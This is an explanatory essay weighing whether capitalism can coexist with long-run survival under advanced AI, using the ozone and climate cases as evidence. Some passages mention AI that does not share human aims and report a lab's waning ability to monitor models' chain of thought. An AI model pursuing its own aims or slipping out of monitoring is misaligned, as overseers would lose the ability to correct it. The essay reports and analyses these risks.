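# Is capitalism compatible with long-run human survival under advanced AI?

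## What the claim says and who makes it

Whether capitalism is compatible with long-run human survival is a question in political economy and the study of catastrophic risk. Critics hold that an economy of competing, profit-seeking firms keeps producing technologies it cannot make safe, and that advanced AI could make this long-standing flaw fatal. Defenders reply that markets have made people richer and safer than any rival system has, and that the danger, if real, has another cause. Both sides use some terms loosely.

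Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people live by wages, and firms compete for profit. In the American AI industry, for example, shareholders own Google and Microsoft, engineers work there for pay, and the two companies compete for the same customers. Market institutions are the rules that make markets work, such as property, contract, prices, company law, liability and competition law. A court applies liability rules, for instance, when it makes a factory pay for poisoning a neighbour's well. A country can change these institutions a great deal and still be capitalist.

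An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it, such as bakery noise that disturbs the family next door. A public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, which gives each person a reason to let others pay. For example, a telescope that spots an incoming asteroid protects even countries that didn't help fund it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, but the Black Death, which killed about one in three Europeans, was not, because Europe recovered.

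Nobody knows how likely such an event is. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gathered some estimates for a public lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, and attributes more than half of that risk to AI that does not share human aims. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. These are considered opinions, but there are no past cases to check them against.

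### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that capitalism will destroy humanity may mean any of four things.

The inevitability claim is that any capitalist economy must end in catastrophe. The commentator Caitlin Johnstone (2026) comes close to it when she writes that capitalism "has no ability to solve the problems" now facing humanity. The milder regulation claim is that capitalism ends in catastrophe unless strong regulation restrains it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, make a similar argument about AI's harms in general. They blame political and economic systems designed for a world without automated thinking, and they call for deep structural reform.

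The present-system claim is that capitalism as it now exists, with its actual firms, laws and governments, will probably end in catastrophe. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick defends a similar claim in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He expects AI to erode liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly, by concentrating capital, even if the AI doesn't malfunction and nobody uses it maliciously. Finally, the comparative claim is that capitalism is more dangerous than some workable alternative. Anyone who makes this claim needs to answer the question in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* of whether socialism can offer a better way of living with this technology than capitalism does.

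Different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Competition for profit defeats every safeguard, including law that governments enforce well | Capitalist countries remove a grave danger, keep it removed, and stay capitalist |
| Regulation | Firms go on doing harm until a law stops them, and the law works | Buyers, investors or insurers restrain firms before any law does; or strong law fails as well |
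| Present-system | Firms drop costly safety promises when rivals press them, and governments let it happen | Existing firms and governments slow dangerous work at real cost to themselves |
| Comparative | A non-capitalist economy handles the same technology more safely | Other systems do as badly or worse, or nobody can make the alternative work |

Survival requires getting past every serious danger. A single success refutes Johnstone's statement that capitalism cannot solve such problems, but it does not prove that capitalism will solve the next one. As for the comparative claim, a failure that Soviet ministries and American firms shared gives no reason to prefer either system.

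### The socialist case

The fullest version of the critics' argument is *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Lovely argued that companies chasing profit push risks onto people who never agreed to bear them. His explanation starts with how the labs are funded. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission. By the end of 2023, Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI in return for 49 per cent of its for-profit arm, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. One developer told Lovely that the heads of these labs want profit largely to raise funds, and their investors then press for profit in earnest.

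Competition between companies adds to the pressure. When Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, which some Google employees had called "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, doubted that anyone's intentions matter much when competition is that intense.

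The best-known episode Lovely discusses is the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's founders gave its nonprofit board a legal duty to humanity and none to investors, so that the pursuit of profit would not corrupt the company. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft then offered a job to every OpenAI employee, and the vast majority threatened to accept. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Lovely reports that the board acted because it distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern. The affair is therefore good evidence about who prevails when a board confronts investors and staff, but weaker evidence that money overruled a safety decision, since the board had not made one.

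Lovely also compares a firm to a badly designed AI system, because both are more-than-human agents that pursue one measurable target at the expense of everything else people value. ExxonMobil's scientists, for example, had established by 1977 that its product warmed the climate, but the company lied about it and kept drilling. He concludes, "In short, it's capitalism versus humanity." His evidence fits the present-system claim best. It comes mostly from a few American companies in a single year and includes no comparison with any other kind of economy.

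Nick Couldry, a media scholar, uses stronger language in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues aims other than those people intended. Couldry starts from a blog post of 6 September 2026 by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was losing its ability to check its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He also wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over their own further development. He proposed to pace self-improvement, which he said "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier", but did not call for a halt.

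Couldry treats that sentence as a symptom of capitalism. He thinks a profound misalignment with human life is inevitable when people develop extraordinarily powerful computation almost exclusively for economic ends, which he lists as corporate profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency. The words "almost exclusively" make this conditional, although it sounds like the inevitability claim. A reader could accept every step and conclude that governments should impose other ends by law. National competition is also an odd thing to blame on capitalism, since a state laboratory with a foreign rival would want to remain at the frontier too. Couldry himself reports that three weeks after the post, OpenAI pulled a model it had been about to release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against his view. He asks whether a company would do the same under greater pressure, say on the eve of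 a $2 trillion stock market flotation. That is a fair question, and the record of the companies' promises is more relevant to it than the theory is.

Socialists disagree about whether the danger exists. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls extinction a fantasy that attracts investment and distracts from the damage AI is already doing. A day later the magazine published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which treats the danger as real and looks to organised labour and state regulation together to confront it. Lovely had already doubted the sales-pitch theory, noting that most of the nearly seven hundred people who signed a 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI were academics, and only one ran a publicly traded company. But the heads of the leading AI labs also signed, so the count is weaker evidence than he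 suggests.

### A free-market economist takes away the remedies

James Miller came to much the same worry from the opposite end of the political spectrum. He has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago, wrote a free-market textbook, and believes that markets have made most people in the developed world richer than medieval kings. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he starts with an externality that people can easily correct, then makes it harder to correct one step at a time.

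Miller begins with a noisy bakery that disturbs only a few households, who probably know the baker. The baker can compensate them in money or bread, or they can move out and leave the house to someone who minds noise less. Economists call this kind of deal Coasean bargaining. If the bakery instead pollutes the air of a whole city, nobody can negotiate with every resident, but a government can measure the smoke and limit it. Miller takes the clean air of almost all cities in rich countries as proof that even imperfect governments manage this. If the pollution spreads over the whole world, no government has authority over everyone, so states must agree with one another, which is hard, as climate change shows.

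Politicians have less reason to prevent pollution when the harm is delayed. A homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years has reason to mend it now even if he plans to sell this year, because a sound roof raises the price, but a politician who leaves office has nothing comparable to sell. Action is even less likely if people disagree about whether the pollution does any harm, nobody knows when the effects will come, and politicians can't understand the mechanism. Miller sees the existential risk from AI this way, with trillions of dollars in profit as an incentive not to act on it.

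Competition is then enough to keep developers going. A firm that slows down expects a rival to overtake it, and a researcher who resigns on principle expects the firm to hire someone nearly as good. Everyone involved could believe they were heading for extinction, be willing to give up a good deal of wealth to lower the odds, and still carry on. This is an AI race in the strict sense, in which each developer goes faster than it would if its rivals also slowed. One reader objected that this reasoning applies better to employees than to chief executives, who decide how a firm spends its money and could spend less of it on making models more powerful.

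Miller tentatively proposes letting AI firms collude, which would need an exception to antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, prices or competition. He admits that such firms might grow too powerful or even take over the world. Another reader pointed out that each member of the cartel would have a large incentive to cheat, and that governments built nuclear weapons even though in theory they could have agreed not to.

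Miller presents his essay as a case against markets in this one domain, but at least half of the failures it describes are political. Markets alone fail to prevent city smog, but government intervention limits the damage. The missing remedy for climate change is an agreement between states, and for delayed harm it is a politician willing to make sacrifices now for a benefit that comes after leaving office.

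### Why nobody pays enough for survival

Leigh's lecture puts a similar thought into a small model. Let P be the probability of extinction, A the stock of potentially dangerous capability, and D the stock of defensive capacity. Then P = P(A, D), where P rises with A and falls with D. For AI, Leigh counts more powerful and more autonomous models, better cyberattack capacity and faster AI-assisted research under A. Under D he puts alignment research, testing, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear. Mitigation effort M can work on either stock:

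dP/dM = (∂P/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂P/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Effort that restrains A or builds D lowers the risk, so both terms are negative. A company keeps the revenue from selling a more capable model, but a better safeguard also protects its rivals' customers and people not yet born, whom it cannot charge. The marginal social benefit of mitigation therefore exceeds the marginal private benefit, and firms supply too little of it. Leigh concludes that the problem is the composition of innovation rather than innovation itself.

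Leigh gives five reasons for the shortfall, and not all of them are market failures. The people with the most to lose from extinction are mostly unborn, so they can't buy insurance, sue or vote, which is a problem for democracies as well as markets. Human survival is also a global public good, and in Leigh's account the free riders are governments, each hoping that other countries will pay for safer laboratories and stronger controls on AI.

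His closest point to a criticism of capitalism is what he calls the innovation externality, which means that A is rewarded more than D. But he names two rewards for capability, profits and strategic advantage, and states pursue strategic advantage even though they have no shareholders. Uncertainty also affects both firms and governments. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire, which strikes about one home in 300 each year, because they have long records. No such records exist for human extinction, so a planning ministry would have to guess too. The last reason is that the public can see a government respond to a crisis but can't see a disaster it prevented. Of the five reasons, two apply only to governments, two apply to both firms and governments, and the innovation externality starts with firms but applies to states as well.

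The two stocks are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Leigh concedes this for biology, where better modelling helps both vaccine designers and people making pathogens. In AI the overlap is somewhat reassuring, because customers pay for models that follow instructions, so that part of D earns revenue. But they will not pay for protection against a low-probability disaster that would fall mostly on other people.

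### The defence

The best-known defence of markets and technology together is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem and that free markets are the most effective way to organise a technological economy. As evidence, he cites past inventions such as the Green Revolution, which answered starvation, and vaccines, which answered pandemics. He also points to 2019, when by his account the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher material living standards than ever before (Fortune, 2023). The record is impressive, but the Green Revolution and the internet, which he also cites, began largely with public or charitable money, so they are better evidence for technology than for markets.

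Andreessen's manifesto dismisses existential risk. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he lists the phrase among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He does have a serious argument against the critics, which is that delay causes deaths too. If AI would have cured a disease five years sooner, the people who die in those five years should be counted among the harms of delay. A critic can accept that and still distinguish between losses humanity recovers from and one it does not. Andreessen's historical examples are all problems that left people alive to solve them.

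His argument about power is stronger. A seller with competitors loses his buyers if he ignores them, whereas a monopoly, a cartel or a central authority can ignore them and keep them. By this reasoning, several competing AI developers are safer than one, because no single owner can dictate terms to everyone else. A state that ran the only laboratory would have no rival to check it. Miller's fear of what colluding AI firms might do supports the point. But the argument depends on competition lasting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that an economy built on scale is "by nature, anti-democratic", and that AI, which needs enormous capital, is therefore anti-democratic too. Friedrich Hayek's case for prices as carriers of scattered knowledge also depends on there being many buyers and sellers.

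Defenders can also cite Leigh to argue that wealth pays for safety. Early cities and factories raised the death rate, but richer societies then built sewers, hospitals and safer workplaces. They also paid the astronomers and seismologists whose detection work, Leigh says, has lowered the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes in recent decades. Private industry produced much of the wealth and governments did much of the spending, which is evidence against the inevitability claim but compatible with the regulation claim.

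Some of Lovely's readers thought the economic system was the wrong frame. One agreed that capitalist competition drives AI development and makes safety harder, but denied that this is unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons and spent a larger share of its output on research in 1980 than the United States did. It was no more careful with dangerous technology, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the Chernobyl accident showed. The reader added that the Chinese state sets much of the direction of its AI industry for reasons of security and growth. Another reader would have accepted the framing "unfettered capitalism versus humanity". A third questioned the analogy between firms and ruthless machines, arguing that current language models seem mostly willing to accept correction and that a company gains nothing by building an agent that would predictably harm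 its customers.

Another reader countered that AI progress depends on accumulating computers, and that private owners who expect to profit from them will accumulate them faster than officials who gain little personally from the decision. The first reader agreed that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but thought the difference was too small to make changing the economic system a useful intervention. Lovely answered that he had described the world as it is and made few claims about a different one. He still saw reason to expect governments to behave differently, because a firm can raise its profits enormously by replacing labour, whereas a government also has to care about stability and popular support, and is more likely to pay to reduce a risk that a firm would pass on to others. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much faster firms would advance AI than states would, although the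 disagreement depends largely on that difference.

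## The ozone layer and the climate: one problem solved, one not

Miller counts pollution that spreads worldwide among the hardest kinds to stop. Market economies have faced two cases in the past fifty years. They have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they are emitting more carbon dioxide than ever.

### How governments phased out CFCs

The ozone layer, which lies 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up to the layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Many American shoppers gave up CFC sprays before the US government banned most of them in 1978, and Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in 1975. But few people choose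 a refrigerator by its coolant, and world CFC production was rising again by the mid-1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Rich countries promised to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. These cuts would not have been enough, so in 1990 they agreed to stop entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The treaty made tightening easy, since a two-thirds vote can speed up an existing schedule for every member, including those that voted against it.

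A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have made CFCs for everyone else. To prevent this, members banned imports of the chemicals from non-members, then exports to them, and then imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers among the members.

China and India still held back until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, for example when a refrigerator factory needs new equipment. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Every country in the world now belongs to the treaty.

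DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for a decade. Around 1980, when it no longer expected new restrictions, it wound down its search for substitutes, because customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it restarted the research and supported international limits. American regulators were by then under legal pressure to act, and a treaty, unlike an American law, would bind DuPont's European competitors. Even so, in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Within three weeks, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

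James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argued that DuPont stood to gain from the ban, because it was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. If they are right, the profit motive favoured protecting the ozone layer as soon as the company expected a law. This is good evidence for the regulation claim, because the same company with the same chemists had let the research lapse when it expected no law. It is also evidence against the inevitability claim, because the countries that removed the danger stayed capitalist.

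### How complete the repair is

Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told governments in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer itself recovers slowly, because the chemicals last for decades. If current policies continue, it should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates, which appear in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, come from the international scientific assessment of 2022. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

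The size of the ozone hole over Antarctica varies with the weather. In 2025 it was one of the smallest in decades (WMO 2026), but in 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds made it the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole together with NASA, still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole covered about 9.6 million square miles on average. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, calculated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

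Scientists have pushed back their forecasts, however. In 2006 they expected ozone-depleting chemicals to fall to their 1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this to happen in 2066. Some of the 17-year delay comes from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. The rest comes from unanticipated emissions, including legal ones.

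The largest legal gap is the exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that a factory converts into something else. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. Instead, use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). A team led by Reimann (2026) estimated typical leakage at 3.6 per cent and calculated that it could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Susan Solomon, a chemist who helped to explain the ozone hole and worked on the study, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in an article from MIT. A seven-year delay is serious but far from failure, and governments could shorten it by ending the exemption.

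### How a carbon price works

Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks, farms and home boilers, so no official could write a sensible rule for each source. Economists mostly recommend putting a price on emissions and letting each polluter decide how much to cut. The government can do this with a carbon tax, which is a charge on each tonne emitted, or with a cap-and-trade market, in which it issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one tonne, and companies buy and sell them.

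Suppose a power station and a steelworks each emit 100 tonnes a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 120. Cutting *a* tonnes costs the power station *a*²/2 euros, so the last tonne it cuts costs *a* euros. The same cut costs the steelworks three times as much, so cutting *b* tonnes costs it 3*b*²/2 euros, and the last tonne it cuts costs 3*b* euros.

If the government orders each to cut 40 tonnes, the last tonne costs the power station €40 and the steelworks €120. This is wasteful, because the power station could have cut another tonne for far less than €120. Total cost is lowest when the last tonne costs both the same, which means *a* = 3*b*. Since *a* + *b* must equal 80, the power station should cut 60 tonnes and the steelworks 20, and the last tonne then costs each €60.

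| | Equal cuts by order | Tax of €60 a tonne | 120 permits, 60 given to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Cuts 40 tonnes for €800 | Cuts 60 tonnes for €1,800 | Cuts 60 tonnes for €1,800 |
| Steelworks | Cuts 40 tonnes for €2,400 | Cuts 20 tonnes for €600 | Cuts 20 tonnes for €600 |
| Total cost of cutting | €3,200 | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| Money that changes hands | None | €7,200 in tax | Steelworks pays power station €1,200 for 20 permits |

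A tax of €60 a tonne produces this result without the government knowing either firm's costs, because each firm cuts until the next tonne would cost more than the tax. With permits, the two firms trade until the price reaches €60. Compared with equal cuts, trading lowers the power station's net cost from €800 to €600 and the steelworks' from €2,400 to €1,800.

The two methods differ when circumstances change. If a recession reduces each firm's emissions to 60 tonnes, the 120 permits cover them exactly, so the price of a permit falls to zero and neither firm has a reason to cut further. Under the tax, both firms would keep cutting, but the government would not know in advance how far emissions would fall.

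### What carbon prices have achieved

The European Union opened the first large carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, in 2005. It covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, more recently, shipping. Governments gave away too many permits at the start, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. After the financial crisis it stayed below €10 for years. Governments later withdrew surplus permits, and in early 2023 the price briefly passed €100.

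Even the cheap permits reduced emissions somewhat. In *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices* (2020), Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin compared industries inside and outside the market and estimated that the market prevented 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the EU's total. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Jonathan Colmer and colleagues followed French manufacturers and found that those in the market cut emissions by 14 to 16 per cent relative to similar firms outside it, with no sign that they produced less. Emissions from sites in the market have fallen by about half since 2005, but much of that fall had other causes, including subsidies for renewable power.

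Carbon pricing is weak mainly because governments apply it to so few emissions and at such low prices. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* found that carbon taxes and markets covered about 28 per cent of world emissions, at an average price of about $19 a tonne. Averaged over all emissions, that is about $5 a tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage.

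Companies have lobbied hard against higher carbon prices, as the critics say, but many voters dislike them too. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 after an election fought largely over it, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025. The lobbying counts against capitalism as it now exists, but voters' opposition is harder to blame on it, since people who own no oil shares also object to more expensive petrol.

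### Who made solar power cheap

Governments had more success making clean energy cheap than making dirty energy expensive. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The price of battery packs fell by a similar proportion over roughly the same period, to a little over $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity.

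Governments paid for much of this, though defenders of markets often cite it as their own success. American public laboratories and the space programme supported early solar cells, Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for twenty years. The cost of solar panels fell by 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), attributes about 60 per cent of that fall to policies that enlarged the market and so gave private companies reason to invest in research and bigger factories.

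China then expanded manufacturing on a scale no other country attempted. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had invested over $50 billion in new solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and held more than 80 per cent of every stage of production. Local governments offered cheap land and state banks offered cheap loans. Yet the leading manufacturers are mostly private companies, and they competed so fiercely that several of the largest lost money in 2024. It is hard to say how much the state and competition each contributed, because the companies would have built less without state help, and that help would have achieved less if the companies had not competed. This history does not support leaving the problem to the market, or the view that competition for profit always makes environmental problems worse.

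### Emissions and warming now

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, an annual estimate by an international team of scientists, projects that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than the year before. Growth in solar and wind power explains part of the projected fall, but the Iran conflict also reduced oil use. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a margin of error from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not have fallen.

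Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use add another 5.1 billion tonnes. The total comes to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that this is more than in any earlier year. But growth in total emissions has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade.

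Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide accumulates. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. At the present rate, they will emit that much in about three and a half years. If emissions began to fall in a straight line today, they would have to reach zero in about seven years to stay within the limit, which almost nobody expects. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country fulfils its pledges.

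Warming of that size would kill many people and do damage that lasts for centuries, but few researchers think it would end humanity. Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, does not forecast human extinction. Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, objected that scientists have studied the worst cases too little to dismiss them. They worried more about famine, war and disease arriving together in a weakened world than about heat killing everyone. On either view, climate change is more useful here as evidence of how market economies handle a slow global danger than as a likely cause of extinction.

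### Degrowth against green growth

In *This Changes Everything* (2014), Naomi Klein argued that climate science reached politicians at the worst possible time, just as they were deregulating industry, privatising utilities and signing free-trade agreements. In one of her examples, Ontario tried to win support for clean energy by requiring solar developers to buy some of their equipment locally, but the World Trade Organization ruled against the policy after Japan and the EU complained. Klein's main target is deregulated capitalism, so her argument fits the regulation claim better than the inevitability claim. Her example is complicated by the fact that forcing developers to buy more expensive local panels slows the spread of solar power.

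Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, has a more general objection. In *Less Is More* (2020) he argued that capitalism needs constant growth, because firms must expand or lose to those that do, and that growth uses up most of the savings from greater efficiency. He wants a planned cut in rich countries' use of energy and materials, with less advertising, beef and air travel but more public services. Supporters call this degrowth and distinguish it from a recession, which is unplanned and hurts the poor most. The philosopher Kohei Saito, in *Slow Down* (2024), thinks degrowth is impossible under capitalism and calls for communities to own essentials such as energy and water. He adds that rich countries look cleaner than they are because they move the damage abroad, for instance to places that mine lithium for their electric cars.

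The economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for adding climate change to models of economic growth, accepts that markets fail badly here. He thinks the remedy is a carbon price high enough to make companies find the cheapest ways to cut emissions themselves. But if that price is set by weighing costs against benefits, it depends on how one values the damage from warming. In his Nobel lecture, the optimal policy under his model allowed about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, more than the UN now projects under current policies. Many climate scientists took this as a sign that the model underestimates the harm.

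Andrew McAfee, a management researcher at MIT, is more optimistic. In *More from Less* (2019) he showed that the United States now uses less steel, copper, fertiliser and water than it once did, although its economy has kept growing. He credits competition, which rewards a company for making a can with less aluminium. But he says that a company saves nothing by polluting less, so he also supports a carbon tax. Hickel replied that McAfee's figures leave out the materials used abroad to make American imports.

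Economies can grow while their emissions fall. The Global Carbon Budget of 2025 counted 35 countries whose fossil emissions fell over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. Britain's emissions have halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by about four-fifths. Imports explain only some of this. Hickel himself, with Jefim Vogel, counted emissions by where people consume goods and found that 11 rich countries had still combined growth with falling emissions between 2013 and 2019. Their paper, *Is Green Growth Happening?* (2023), argues that these cuts are too slow. At the rates achieved, those countries would need on average more than 200 years to cut their emissions by 95 per cent. They would also greatly exceed their fair share of what the world can still emit, though this depends on Vogel and Hickel's view of what is fair.

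A rough calculation shows how much growth matters. Emissions equal the size of the economy multiplied by emissions per unit of output, so their growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of those two things:

growth of emissions ≈ growth of output + growth of emissions per unit of output

Over the past decade the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year and total carbon dioxide emissions by 0.3 per cent, so emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.7 per cent a year. If growth had stopped and that improvement had continued, total emissions would have fallen at the same rate and halved in about 25 years. Hickel is therefore right that growth makes the task harder, but stopping it would not be enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. In 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy, fossil emissions fell by only about 5 per cent. The improvement might also slow down without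 growth, because growing economies replace old power stations and cars sooner.

Cleaner technology can cut emissions further than degrowth can, because an economy that still burns coal cannot reach zero emissions by shrinking, while one that runs on solar power can double in size without emitting much more. Degrowth also depends on voters accepting lower consumption for decades, and many of them have rejected a modest carbon tax. But green growth has yet to reduce total world emissions, so its supporters are also relying on something that has not happened.

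### What AI adds and what it saves

The critics have a new example in AI. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. It estimated that their current electricity use caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, less than half of one per cent of the world's fossil emissions, and projected about 300 million tonnes by 2035. Other forecasts of demand are higher. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that data centres would need 171 to 219 gigawatts of power by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, and that AI would account for around 70 per cent of the 2030 demand.

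The effect on individual companies is much larger. Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft reported a rise of 29 per cent since 2020, according to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) for the German Informatics Society. Both companies had promised deep cuts by 2030. Google has bought a great deal of clean power, and reported that emissions from its data centres' energy use fell by 12 per cent in 2024 even though their electricity use rose by 27 per cent. A large part of its remaining emissions comes from its supply chain, including the manufacture of equipment.

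AI can also save energy. In 2016 DeepMind used it to control the cooling in one of Google's data centres and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI to predict where planes would leave contrails, the streaks of cloud that trap heat. Pilots changed altitude to avoid those places on 70 test flights. Satellite images showed 54 per cent less contrail, and the flights used about 2 per cent more fuel. Both results were measured, but each covers only one small system.

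The larger figures are projections. The IEA estimated that if industries everywhere adopted existing AI tools, they could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, several times what data centres would add, but it warned that nothing guaranteed they would do so. Schön and colleagues point to rebound effects, in which people use more energy or transport when it becomes cheaper. One of their case studies concerns the oil and gas industry, where a company that finds oil more cheaply has reason to pump more. Whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall therefore depends largely on energy prices and the law. Without a high carbon price to encourage firms to use AI to save fuel, they will use it for whatever is most profitable.

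### Why ozone was easier

Governments have also used the Montreal Protocol to limit greenhouse gases. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty with the same kind of schedule, fund and trade limits. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and WMO expects the agreement to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. So neither capitalism nor the climate as such makes the problem insoluble, but carbon dioxide is harder to limit because of who emits it and what it would cost to stop.

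A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, which were a minor product for DuPont. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and thousands of companies produce them for billions of users. DuPont remained much the same company after giving up CFCs, but an oil company that gave up oil would not. Private ownership is only part of the obstacle, since state-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil and gas. The Soviet Union, whose industry was state-owned, obtained a clause in the Montreal Protocol that let it finish the CFC plants in its five-year plan.

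Replacing CFCs cost little compared with the harm they caused. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates. The US government expected the Montreal Protocol to cost Americans $21 billion and bring them more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. The US would have gained more than $1 trillion even if no other country had acted. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Nordhaus and a colleague estimated that Americans would pay $325 billion for $12 billion in benefits. On these estimates, a US government that cared only about its own citizens would have joined the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol, whether the country's factories were privately or publicly owned.

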